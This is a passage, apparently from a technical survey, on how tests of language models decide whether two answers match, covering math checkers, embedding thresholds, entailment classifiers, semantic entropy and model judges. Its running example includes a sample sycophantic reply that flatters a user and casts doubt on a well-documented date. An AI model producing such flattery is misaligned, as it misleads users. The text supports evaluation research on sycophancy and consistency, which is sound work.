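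*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured this for three checkers that researchers often use to train models on mathematics. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics collections, had language models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the reference answer. Two people labelled 1,000 examples, some of them from a fifth collection in general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (κ = 0.93). The percentages in the table are specificities, which Huang and colleagues call recall, for answers from one strong reasoning model.

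| Checker | How it compares | Mathematics (four collections) | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | mainly strings | 78–92% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | parses LaTeX | 86–95% | 58% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | parses LaTeX | 88–95% | 47% |

In every collection, at least 98% of the pairs that the checkers accepted truly matched. When such a checker rejects a pair, however, it is often wrong. Parsing helps, but on the science questions even the best checker rejected more than 40% of matching answers.

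One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. Another gave n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the reference had the binomial coefficient "n choose 4". Both answers are correct, but a program needs extra information to recognize this. In the first case, it needs to be told that the question asks for an angle, which a rule that compares only the two answers cannot take into account.

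Huang and colleagues also found that the Hugging Face checker's specificity fell as the models that wrote the answers improved. Stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers take more complicated forms. Specificity measured on an older model's answers may therefore overstate the checker's specificity on a newer model's answers.

Answers written as computer code can also be compared by running them. Saparina and Lapata treat two database queries as the same if they return the same results. This ignores all differences in wording, but the result depends on what the database contains. One of their examples is the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers, so the two readings give different queries. If every horror film in the database has a budget of 20 million, both queries return the same list, and the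 comparison wrongly counts them as the same. Running the queries on several databases makes this error less likely.

### How often rules reject matching answers

Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that rule-based checkers can wrongly mark many matching answers as different. They took 50,000 pairs, each made of a model's answer and a reference answer, that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged to match. A rule-based checker built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of the pairs, while a small neural network they had trained for the task accepted 78.7%.

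Gemini had already accepted every pair, so neither figure shows how often a checker wrongly returns "same", and a program that always returned "same" would have scored 100%. Gemini's verdicts were also the training labels for the small network, so part of its advantage comes from having learned to imitate the standard it was tested against. Math-Verify's 22.2% depends on the test data and labels. Huang and colleagues got 47% from it on questions that Ma and colleagues had collected, using answers from another model and labels from GPT-4o. The rule-based checker did worst when the answer was a list or a phrase. It trailed the trained network by a wide margin in physics and engineering and by a narrower one in economics, where more of the answers are multiple choice.

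Rules fail on mathematics as well. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model with 7 billion parameters answer each of over 250,000 mathematics problems four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required box. Two language models reviewed these answers and agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

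The abstract describes the 38.5% as a share of the model's responses, but it is a share of the rejections. The model wrote about a million answers, and less than 9% of them were wrongly rejected. The 38.5% matters to a tester who reads reports of changed answers, because roughly that share of the reports would waste their time. Wrong rejections also slow the training of models that learn from the checker's verdicts.

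Xu and colleagues sorted the wrong rejections into seven classes with 31 subtypes. The table gives one of their examples for each class.

| Class | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and syntax | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Mathematical notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of numbers | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Language and context | Any odd number of participants | odd |
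| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Choice of symbols | P(x) | p(x) |

The language class was the largest, followed by formatting and notation. Formatting is the easiest to fix, since a programmer can write a rule for a missing degree sign or a stray space. The language class is hard to handle with rules because each phrase is different. It is also the closest to free text in general, so most errors in comparing answers about history or medicine will probably resemble the mismatch between "any odd number of participants" and "odd".

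Some of these rejections are less clearly errors than others. 85.71 is an approximation of 600/7, so whether the two count as the same answer depends on whether the question asked for an exact value. Xu and colleagues also give 1.27% and 1.3% as an example of harmless rounding, which is fair for most exercises but would be a serious loss of precision when comparing two interest rates. In statistics, P(x) and p(x) can stand for different quantities. The reviewing models accepted these kinds of answers, so a stricter reader would count somewhat fewer than 87,000.

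Suppose a model keeps its answer on 99% of question pairs in general science, and a tester checks it with a comparator that never returns a false "same" but has a specificity of 47%. The comparator returns "same" for about 46.5% of the pairs. A statistical certificate computed from that count would be valid but not very informative. The real figure would probably be higher, because all these studies compared a model's answer with a reference that someone else wrote. A relational specification compares two replies from one model, which tend to share habits such as writing "J" or "N·m" for the unit of work. None of the three papers measured that case.

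A common remedy is to apply the rules first and pass only the pairs they reject to a neural network, as Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both did. This also helps with a certificate, because every acceptance by the rules rests on an explicit calculation and doubts about the network's accuracy apply only to the remaining pairs.

### What the extracted answer leaves out

Suppose a model must end its reply with a line that gives only the year. To the plain question about the pigeon, it replies, "Martha died in Cincinnati in 1914. Answer: 1914". To the user who thinks it was 1915, it replies, "That's a great point, and many people would agree with you. The records from that period are unreliable. Answer: 1914". Extraction returns 1914 both times, so the pair satisfies the rule. But the second reply flatters the user and casts doubt on a well-documented date, which may leave a reader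 still thinking it was 1915.

A proof or confidence bound computed on extracted answers applies to the model and the extractor together, g(f(x)). This guarantee covers everything used by a program that only copies the extracted year into a table, but it covers just one line of a reply that a person reads in full. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that TinyV has this limit, since it checks only the boxed answer and ignores the reasoning before it. The text outside the box may argue for a different answer.

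One could extract more than the year, such as a label for how confident the reply sounds. But a simple pattern can't detect confidence, because there are too many ways to express doubt. The extractor would have to be a neural network, and the proof would then depend on a second network, which exact match was attractive for avoiding. Flattery raises the same problem. A crude partial check is to run extraction on the whole text as well as the final line and flag any reply that mentions a second year. This would catch the open concession "you may be right about 1915" but miss the flattering reply above.

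Answer extraction does not work for texts such as summaries, letters of advice or translations, because they have no final line that carries their meaning. Deciding whether two such texts count as the same requires another method of comparison.

### When the format changes the answer

Extracting an answer from a finished reply doesn't change the reply, but adding a format instruction to the prompt may change the model's answer. If I is an instruction such as "reply with one letter", a test on the formatted prompts compares f(x₁ + I) with f(x₂ + I). The result may not hold for users who never give that instruction, because they receive f(x₁) and f(x₂).

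*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of testing the same model on the same questions. In one, the model saw the options and picked a letter. In the other, it saw only the question and wrote an answer, and a second language model checked whether that answer matched the reference.

Chandak and colleagues compared both methods with Math-Verify, a rule-based checker of written answers, on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which corrects for chance and has the same scale as κ. Matching written answers scored 0.97 even with a matching model of only 1.7 billion parameters, while multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model received credit for a question it got wrong when it wrote its own answer. The comparison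 treats Math-Verify's judgments as correct, although it rejects some correct answers. On MATH it accepted about 95% of the matching answers in Huang and colleagues' test, so its mistakes cannot explain a gap of this size.

Two variants of multiple choice also fell short. When the model had to judge each option separately as true or false, agreement was 0.43. When it saw no options and the test took the option it gave the highest probability as its answer, agreement was 0.07.

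The options evidently help the model. To see how much the options alone reveal, Chandak and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to pick the right one without seeing the question. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, so guessing would give 10%, and 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. On the 126 that human annotators considered specific enough to answer without options, removing the options lowered the scores of the tested models by more than 20%, and the best of them reached 60%.

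Chandak and colleagues also noticed that a model usually tries to solve a multiple-choice question before turning to the options. If its result is not among them, it tries again or goes through the options one by one until it settles on one. The letter it gives can therefore differ from the answer it would have given a user who asked the question without options.

In a test of sycophancy, multiple choice could push the result either way. Suppose the options for the pigeon question are 1912, 1913, 1914 and 1915. A model that would have written 1916 to one user and 1917 to another must choose from the list and may pick 1915 both times, which hides the change. But the list also presents the user's mistaken 1915 as a plausible answer, which may make the model more likely to agree with the user. Faghih and colleagues avoided multiple choice in their study of paraphrases because it restricts how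 much answers can vary. Chandak and colleagues measured how often answers were correct, not how often two answers agreed, so the size of the effect on a relational specification remains unknown.

Options do help by showing how specific an answer should be. A list of four years, for example, shows that the day does not matter. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they removed the options, because many questions had relied on them to show what kind of answer was wanted. The question itself can include this information ("In which year did the last passenger pigeon die?") without suggesting an answer. A tester who still prefers options can check how they affect the result by giving the model a sample of question pairs both with and without them and comparing the written replies by hand.

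## Similarity scores and entailment classifiers

A summary or a letter of advice has no final line to extract, so a comparator has to work on the whole text. Two kinds of small neural network can do this. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the comparator checks how close the two lists are. An entailment classifier takes both answers at once and predicts whether one follows from the other.

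### Answers as vectors

An embedding model maps a text to a vector, usually with a few hundred entries. Its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar directions, so the comparator looks at the angle between the vectors u and v of the two answers, measured by its cosine:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two answers count as the same if their cosine is above a chosen threshold. (This relation is not transitive, since two small angles can add up to a large one.)

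In a toy model of the score, every word has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and an answer's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If two answers have m and n distinct words and share s of them, their cosine similarity is s/√(mn). The two long sentences about the Cincinnati Zoo that differ only in the year score 0.89, the same as their F1 score, while "1 September 1914" and "1914" score 1/√3, or 0.58. The toy model therefore ranks the contradictory pair above the compatible one, as word overlap does.

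Real embedding models do better than this. They place "died" and "perished" close together, so a change of wording lowers the similarity score only slightly. But "1914" and "1915" also appear in very similar sentences, so a model trained on such sentences will tend to place them close together.

Qiu and Miikkulainen, in *Semantic Density*, describe an ideal embedding as one that gives equivalent answers identical vectors, unrelated answers vectors at right angles, and contradictory answers vectors in opposite directions. They say most existing embedding models measure similarity of meaning poorly. These models also cannot encode an answer in the context of its question, only the question and answer together as one text. In the toy model, "1914" and "1915" have a cosine of 0. Putting "When did the last passenger pigeon die?" before both raises it to 6/7, or 0.86, because the two texts now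 share the question's words.

### Setting a threshold

Cho and colleagues used an embedding threshold in their metamorphic testing study, then checked by hand how often their reports were wrong. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 earlier papers and built a tool that applies 36 of them. They ran the tool on 1,000 items from a public data set for each of four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Nous Hermes 2, an open model.

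This came to 561,267 tests, each an original input with its altered version or versions. On average the models broke the rules in 18% of tests, ranging from 0% to 80% across the 36 relations. By task, the rate was lowest in question answering (12%) and highest in relation extraction (32%). In roughly another quarter of the tests, the model followed the rule but answered the original input incorrectly, an error that a consistency rule is not meant to catch.

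Cho and colleagues compared free-text answers from question answering and relation extraction using paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, popular embedding model. They started with a threshold of 0.6, inspected trial pairs by hand, and moved to the values at which 75% of the real faults remained. These were 0.8 for similarity and 0.4 for dissimilarity. They needed both thresholds because some of their rules require the same answer and others require a different one.

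The paper's description of these two thresholds allows two procedures. Its wording suggests a strict one, in which a sameness rule passes only above 0.8 and a difference rule passes only below 0.4. But the stated reason for having two thresholds was to reduce false alarms, which fits a lenient procedure better. Under that procedure, a sameness rule fails only below 0.4 and a difference rule fails only above 0.8. A pair that scores 0.6 therefore fails either rule under the strict procedure and passes either under the lenient one. For a sameness rule, the strict procedure wrongly judges more pairs different and the lenient one wrongly judges more pairs the same, so anyone who reuses the thresholds should check the code first.

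### What the hand check found

To see how many of the reports were real, the three authors drew three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation, 967 in all, and divided them among themselves. They judged 62% to be real faults. (The paper is not consistent about its own totals. Its introduction mentions 937 checked violations, and one of its tables adds up to 549,548 tests. Neither difference changes the picture.)

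The 62% is an average over combinations, not the share of real faults among the roughly 100,000 reports, because relations that fired often and relations that rarely fired contributed equally to the sample. It also covers only pairs that the tool reported. Nobody checked the pairs it passed, so the study gives no estimate of how often the threshold wrongly judged a pair to be the same.

Faulty changes to the input, which do not involve the comparator, were the most common cause of false alarms. Either the change altered the meaning when it should not have, or it did too little when the rule expected a different answer.

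Its own errors were mostly in the two free-text tasks. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because cosine similarity did not match "unknown" with another way of saying the same thing. The data for this task include questions that the passage does not answer, so such replies are often right. "Unknown" and "the passage does not say" share no words, and the embedding model evidently did not place pairs like this close enough together. A test for sycophancy would have the same problem whenever a model declines to answer. One could use a list of phrases to map all such replies to a single label before comparing them, but the list will have gaps. In relation extraction, the false alarms included the pairs of different right answers described earlier. The entailment task, which has only three possible outputs, had no false alarms from comparing outputs.

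Earlier metamorphic testing of language software had reported false alarm rates anywhere from 0% to 57%, so 38% is not unusual.

Cho and colleagues also ran all 99,099 failing tests nine more times. Among false alarms caused by faulty inputs, 46% recurred in every run, since the faulty input was still there. Only 0% to 11% of those caused by the output comparison did, depending on the type, because the model often worded its answer differently the next time and the pair then passed. Trusting only reports that recur in all ten runs would therefore remove nearly all the false alarms from the output comparison, but it would also remove the 79% of real faults that didn't recur every time.

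In the magazine column *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026), one of the study's authors, writes that the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle", meaning that the tester now relies partly on a second program to decide what is correct. Terragni advises teams to rerun the same tests after every change to a model or prompt and check whether the failure rate changes. A constant comparator error then matters less, because it is present before and after the change. But the error stays constant only if the new version writes like the old one. An update that made replies longer could raise the failure rate without making the answers less consistent.

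### Entailment in both directions

An entailment classifier takes an ordered pair of texts and returns one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the second text follows from the first, "contradiction" means that the two cannot both be true, and "neutral" covers everything else. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used DeBERTa-large, a network trained on a large collection of sentence pairs with these labels. They believed they were the first to find matching answers to a question by checking for entailment in both directions.

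One entailment test puts the question before each answer, joins the two resulting texts with a separator, and runs the classifier. It then swaps the texts and runs the classifier again. The answers count as the same only if both runs return "entailment". Including the question "What is the capital of France?" lets the answer "Paris" entail "The capital of France is Paris".

For the pigeon question, a classifier that made no mistakes would return these labels:

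| First answer | Second answer | First to second | Second to first | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1914 | September 1st, 1914 | entailment | entailment | same |
| 1 September 1914 | 1914 | entailment | neutral | different |
| 1914 | 1915 | contradiction | contradiction | different |

Real classifiers make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand from each of two question sets and found that the entailment test was right on 92.7% of the trivia samples and 95.3% of the samples from conversations about a passage. The answers were mostly short and came from an earlier-generation model with 13 billion parameters. These accuracy figures do not show whether the test more often judged different answers to be the same or equivalent answers to be different.

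The entailment test's accuracy also depends on the quality of the answers. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, many answers became nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. The test was right on only 61% of 100 hand-labelled cases from this setting. A person would struggle with such answers too, but a comparator has to judge whatever the model produces, and a specification that covers unusual prompts will lead to some strange answers.

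### Classifier or threshold

McCabe and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same data. With the help of a language model, they wrote 131 questions that each have several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. The table shows how often each method agreed with that person about whether two answers had the same meaning, on the questions that drew more than one distinct answer.

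| Method | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| Entailment classifier, both directions | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini asked about entailment, both directions | 84% |
| Embedding, linking answers at cosine 0.95 or above | 82% |
| Embedding, 0.925 or above | 82% |
| Embedding, 0.90 or above | 79% |
| Embedding, 0.85 or above | 66% |

With a well-chosen threshold, the similarity score comes within three points of the classifier, and it does slightly better on one of the other measures McCabe and colleagues report. But lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 loses 13 points. The embedding model here differs from the one Cho and colleagues used, and a threshold that suits one model can be far too loose for another, so a threshold taken from a paper needs to be tested again. The best threshold also depends on the answers. McCabe and colleagues could see which values worked because they had human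 labels for every answer. A tester who labels a few hundred pairs to set the threshold can use the same labels to check a classifier, which in its basic form has no threshold to set.

Embeddings take less computation than the classifier when a tester wants to compare many answers with each other. Embedding 1,000 answers takes 1,000 runs of the network, however many pairs the tester compares, while the classifier needs two runs for every pair. The difference hardly matters for a rule that compares one answer with one other.

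### Sorting many answers into groups

Kuhn and colleagues needed to do just that for semantic entropy, their measure of how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer. They sampled ten answers to a question and sorted them with a simple procedure:

1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
2. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing group. If the two-way test returns "same", add the answer to that group.
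3. If it matches no group, start a new one with it. Continue until no answers are left.

If a share p_c of the answers, or of the probability the model gives them, falls in group c, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

Semantic entropy is 0 if all answers fall in one group and grows as they spread across more groups. In an example from the paper, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, they have an entropy of 1.36 bits. Grouping the first two lowers this to 0.47 bits, which better reflects that the model is fairly sure of the answer.

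Farquhar and colleagues kept this design in 2024. They explain on their group's blog that for longer answers they replaced the strict test with a looser "non-defeating" one, which appears to be the one-way rule described earlier (entailment in at least one direction and no contradiction).

Step 2 saves time by comparing a new answer with only one member of each group. This is safe for an equivalence relation, because an answer that matches one member then matches them all. The looser rule is not transitive, so the shortcut makes the result depend on the order in which the answers arrive. For example, a classifier that makes no mistakes might receive three answers to the pigeon question: "1 September 1914", "1914" and "2 September 1914".

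Suppose they arrive in that order. "1 September 1914" starts a group. "1914" follows from it, so it joins. "2 September 1914" contradicts the group's first member, so it starts a group of its own. Two answers are now in one group and one in the other:

$$H = -\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.92 \text{ bits}.$$

If "1914" arrives first, each of the full dates entails it, so both join its group without being compared with each other, and the entropy is 0. The same three answers can therefore make the model look uncertain or perfectly certain, depending on their order. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with "1914" give 0 bits and the other four give 0.92. The strict two-way test gives three groups and 1.58 bits in every order, but only by treating "1914", which is consistent with both full dates, as a third meaning.

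Kuhn and colleagues note in an appendix that their classifier sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the groups might depend on the order of comparison. They saw no noticeable effect when they inspected the results. They used the strict test, for which order matters only when the classifier errs, whereas under the looser rule it matters even if the classifier is perfect.

A rule that compares exactly two answers avoids this problem because there is only one comparison to make. The problem returns when a tester sends twenty rewordings of a question and reports how many different answers came back. The tester can avoid it by comparing all pairs and reporting how many conflict instead. In the example, one of the three pairs conflicts, whatever the order of the answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, which take 90 runs of the classifier. That is also the most the grouping procedure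 would need.

### Longer answers

Both versions of the entailment test have trouble with longer answers, largely regardless of the classifier's quality. Suppose there are k true details a reply might mention, such as the bird's name, the zoo and the day, and each reply includes each detail with probability ½, independently of the others. All the replies are then correct and none conflict. Two replies entail each other only if they mention exactly the same details, which happens with probability (½)ᵏ. At least one entails the other with probability 2(¾)ᵏ − (½)ᵏ.

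| Optional details | Two-way test returns "same" | One-way rule returns "same" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 72% |
| 5 | 3% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |

These are the specificities of a perfect classifier, assuming extra true details do not change the answer. The one-way rule slows the decline but does not stop it, because two replies can each contain something the other lacks.

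Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found this pattern in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to questions about Wikipedia passages, and the number of groups rose with the average length of the answers (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together). If ten answers all end up in separate groups, the version of semantic entropy that counts answers is log₂10, about 3.3 bits, whatever the answers are. The answers in their experiment were at most about 14 words long, and Llama 3.1's averaged 4.1 words across five sets of questions, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2. A typical chatbot reply is many times longer, so a two-way test on whole replies would find a difference nearly every time.

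To handle paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues extract the separate claims from a text, generate questions that each claim might answer, have the model answer those questions several times, and measure the entropy of the short answers. A tester could adapt this to a relational specification by using each reply to answer the same questions and comparing the answers. The comparisons would then involve short answers, where the test works best. But language models extract the claims and write the questions, and they can lose or distort a claim at either step. If the extraction drops the sentence in which the model concedes that the user may be right about 1915, the comparison will not include that concession.

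### Repairs and what they gain

Qiu and Miikkulainen object that grouping answers with a yes-or-no test ignores how far apart two answers are. They use an entailment model to estimate a distance d between answers and score each pair as 1 − d², so equivalent answers score 1, unrelated answers ½ and contradictory answers 0. They count an answer as trustworthy if it is close to many other likely answers.

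Nguyen and colleagues do without groups as well. For n answers a₁, …, aₙ and a similarity score f, they first add up how much an answer aᵢ resembles every answer in the sample, itself included:

$$S_i = e^{f(a_i,\,a_1)/\tau} + \dots + e^{f(a_i,\,a_n)/\tau}.$$

Here τ is a scale factor. The measure of uncertainty is the average of −log Sᵢ over the n answers. An answer that resembles many others has a large Sᵢ and so lowers the uncertainty. Semantic entropy is the special case in which each term of the sum is 1/n if the two answers are in the same group and 0 otherwise. For an answer in a group with c members, Sᵢ is c/n, and the average reduces to the entropy of the group sizes.

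Each method's score was the probability that it gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaged over five sets of questions, the new measure raised this score from 0.79 to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.80 to 0.84 for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. For Llama 2, which gave shorter answers, the score rose only from 0.79 to 0.80, which fits the explanation that answer length was the problem.

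Some of the four-point gain may come from how the answers were marked. For f, Nguyen and colleagues used a score based on the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that two texts share in the same order. They also marked answers by word overlap with a reference answer, which gives an advantage to a measure based on shared words.

McCabe and colleagues repaired a different fault. Ten samples often miss a model's rarer answers, so the measured entropy tends to be too low. They borrowed a correction that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If k groups appear among n answers and f₁ of the groups contain a single answer, the estimated total number of groups is

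$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}.$$

They combined this with a second estimate taken from the classifier's entailment probabilities. The correction brought the entropy from ten samples closer to the value from 100 samples for all five models on all four question sets. For one model on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.79 to 0.69.

The correction takes the groups as given, and McCabe and colleagues note that a classifier can raise the entropy by wrongly splitting answers. The correction also makes such errors worse. Suppose ten answers all mean 1914 and the classifier wrongly puts two of them each in a separate group. There are now three groups, two of them with a single answer, so the formula estimates 3 × 10/8, or 3.75, different meanings where there is only one.

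These gains are all in detecting uncertain or wrong answers. A relational specification requires a verdict on whether two particular answers are the same, and a graded score gives one only after somebody has chosen a threshold. None of the papers measured whether its score, cut at a threshold, separates same from different better than the two-way test does. In 2026, Terragni still listed comparators that can handle the ambiguity of language among the open problems for researchers.

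### Numbers and negation

Changing one digit or one small word can reverse an answer, and a rule against sycophancy most needs a reliable comparator in these cases. For example, a model might tell one user "You are right that it was 1915" and another "You are not right that it was 1915". In the toy model of embeddings, the two sentences have a cosine of √(7/8), or 0.94, well above every threshold that Cho and colleagues considered. A real embedding model may register "not" more strongly, but it would still err toward scoring the two replies as too similar.

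An entailment classifier has a label for contradiction, so it should do better on pairs that differ only in a number or a negation. How much better is unclear, because none of the accuracy figures above covers those pairs separately. One of the relations Cho and colleagues tested adds a negation to the input and requires a different answer, and the models broke it in 27% of tests. That figure doesn't settle the question either, because it combines cases in which a model ignored the negation with cases in which the comparator did.

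A tester can measure this by taking a few hundred real replies, changing one date or figure in each, or inserting or removing a "not", and running the comparator on each original and its altered version. After a quick read to discard edits that left the meaning unchanged, the share of remaining pairs that the comparator calls different is its sensitivity to these kinds of changes. This takes almost no human labeling, unlike measuring general accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues say that their method would need a different similarity score for mathematical expressions and computer code. The symbolic checkers and test runs already described are the better choice for those.

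## Language models as judges of sameness

A model judge is a general language model that receives two answers, usually with the question, and a prompt that defines a match. The tester can specify in the prompt how much rounding to allow, whether another name for the same thing counts, and whether expressed doubt is part of the answer. An entailment classifier applies the same three labels to every pair of texts and cannot follow an instruction such as "ignore the day of the month". However, small changes to the judge's prompt can reverse its verdict.

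### What a judge receives and returns

Chandak and colleagues used such a judge in their comparison of written answers with multiple choice. Their prompt contains the question, a reference answer and the tested model's response, along with these rules:

- The response must contain at least as much information as the reference.
- It may be more specific ("Labrador" for "dog"), and it may add further correct answers.
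- Different wording does not matter.
- Two numbers match only if they differ by less than 1% of their average.

The judge reasons in writing and then returns 1 for a match or 0 for no match.

*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge sparser instructions. To answer the benchmark's questions, a model must combine facts from hundreds of documents. The judge, a large open model called DeepSeek-V3, receives the problem and two answers and decides whether they have "identical values or meaning", regardless of notation. It writes an explanation and ends with yes or no. The prompt has no rule on rounding or extra detail, but such a rule is largely unnecessary because tested models must give numbers to two decimal places and dates as a year and month. Every correct reply about the passenger pigeon would therefore read "1914-09", and the judge would not have to decide whether dates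 with different levels of detail match.

Both prompts tell the judge not to work out the right answer. Chandak and colleagues have evidence that this makes the task easier. On the MATH competition problems, DeepSeek-V3 agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker when it compared responses with a reference answer (Scott's π of 0.98). Agreement fell to 0.72 when it had no reference and had to decide for itself whether a response was correct. A relational test should therefore ask the judge whether two answers match, not whether both are right.

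A relational test also has two prompts, so the tester must choose which one to give the judge. If the judge gets the plain question about the pigeon with the replies "1914" and "You are right", it lacks the context to interpret the second reply. The version in which the user suggests 1915 supplies that context, but the user's opinion may then bias the judge as it did the tested model. Requiring replies that make sense without the prompt, as suggested for exact match, avoids both problems.

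### How three prompts rule on the pigeon answers

The four answers from the start were A ("on 1 September 1914"), B ("1914"), C ("1914, though the records are uncertain") and D ("you are right, 1915"). The table shows the verdicts that follow from reading each prompt literally. Chandak and colleagues' prompt needs two columns because one answer serves as the reference. The last column applies VISTA's instruction to ignore differences in wording or level of detail.

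| Pair | Chandak and colleagues, first answer as reference | Chandak and colleagues, second answer as reference | Lu and colleagues | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | different | same | different | same |
| B and C | same | different | different | unclear |
| B and D | same | same | different | different |

The prompts disagree on every pair. The disagreement in the third row is the most serious, because a rule against sycophancy exists to catch pairs like B and D. The 1% rule causes it, since 1914 and 1915 differ by about 0.05% of their average. Under this rule, any year from 1895 to 1933 matches 1914. The rule did little harm where Chandak and colleagues used it, because the numeric answers in their benchmarks come mostly from physics, chemistry, engineering and mathematics, where 1% is a reasonable allowance for rounding. But someone who used the prompt for history questions could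 certify a model as not sycophantic even if it agreed with every wrong date its users proposed.

A capable judge would probably notice that a year is not a measurement and reject the pair despite its instructions, but a different model might follow them. In the second row, VISTA's instruction lets the judge decide whether doubt counts as a detail.

The prompt is therefore part of the specification, and so is the model that reads it. Write J for the judge, m for the model it runs on, p for its prompt and q for the question. The output relation is then

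$$S(a, b) \;\text{ holds if and only if }\; J_{m,p}(q, a, b) = \text{"same"}.$$

Changing m or p changes the requirement, even if the tested model stays the same. No one can later check a certificate that names neither. Chandak and colleagues note that judges once had to run on companies' servers, where the company could withdraw the model. They add that open models now remove this problem because anyone can store them.

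Settings also matter for rule-based checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes an audit using mathematical answers rewritten into forms known to be equivalent. Two configurations of the same software library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewritten answers.

For the pigeon question, a tester could instruct the judge to require equal years, ignore extra detail that does not conflict with the other answer, and count a difference in confidence as a difference. Applied literally, these instructions group A with B and separate both from C and D. Trying a draft prompt on a handful of such answers takes minutes and would have exposed the tolerance rule. Measuring how often the judge errs on real replies takes a larger set of pairs with human labels.

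### Agreement with people on short answers

Chandak and colleagues collected such labels for two benchmarks whose answers are in ordinary language. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, each of four models answered 200 of 800 questions. On GPQA-Diamond, all four models answered all 198 questions. Two of the researchers independently graded every response against the reference on a scale from 1 to 5, using web search and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA question, where they graded four responses at once.

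They then kept only the questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

They again measured agreement with Scott's π. If 70% of the responses are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the human grader 70% of the time but has a π of about −0.18.

On this measure, recent large models from DeepSeek and Meta agreed with a human grader about as closely as the second human did. A Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters came close. Models that judged correctness without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the errors made by two of the strongest came from accepting wrong answers. Chandak and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured responses from their own model. Replacing one judge with another hardly changed the ranking of 17 tested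 models.

The human graders and the judge followed nearly the same written rules, including the 1% tolerance and the permission to add detail, so the study measured agreement on one clearly stated definition of sameness. That is good practice, but it means the result doesn't show whether the definition suits other purposes. Anyone who adopts the prompt also adopts its treatment of dates, and human graders who applied the same tolerance to years would have agreed with the judge's mistake.

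The filtering also removed the hardest cases, including questions with several right answers. It reduced the shares of law, psychology and history, whose questions more often depend on the answer options. The researchers also had reasoning models put the final answer in marked tags and graded only that part. The near-human agreement therefore applies to short answers on questions with one right answer. Two whole replies to a user would be harder to compare, especially if the only difference is that one of them partly gives in.

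Saparina and Lapata used a language model judge in their work on ambiguous questions because word overlap can miss equivalent answers. For example, "the early Polish state" and "Poland" share no words, so their F1 score is 0. In preliminary experiments, they compared Qwen3 judges with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters and found that the accuracy of the verdicts differed by 1.4% on average. The smaller judge was usually stricter and tended to reject less obvious rewordings, which would be false differents in a relational test.

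A small, strict judge can be acceptable, since wrongly judging two answers different does not invalidate a certificate. It would be a worse choice if its strictness varied with style, because a model that answers one user plainly and another elaborately would then fail more often than a model that is equally consistent in substance but always writes the same way.

### Judging longer comments

Kim and colleagues used language model judges to compare longer texts, because their study of scientific reviews produced 65,704 pairs of critical comments, too many for people to compare. They gave each judge both comments, the paper's text, its relevant figures and any supplementary files, and asked for one of four labels: different target, same target but different criticism, same criticism but different evidence, or the same throughout. They counted the last two as similar.

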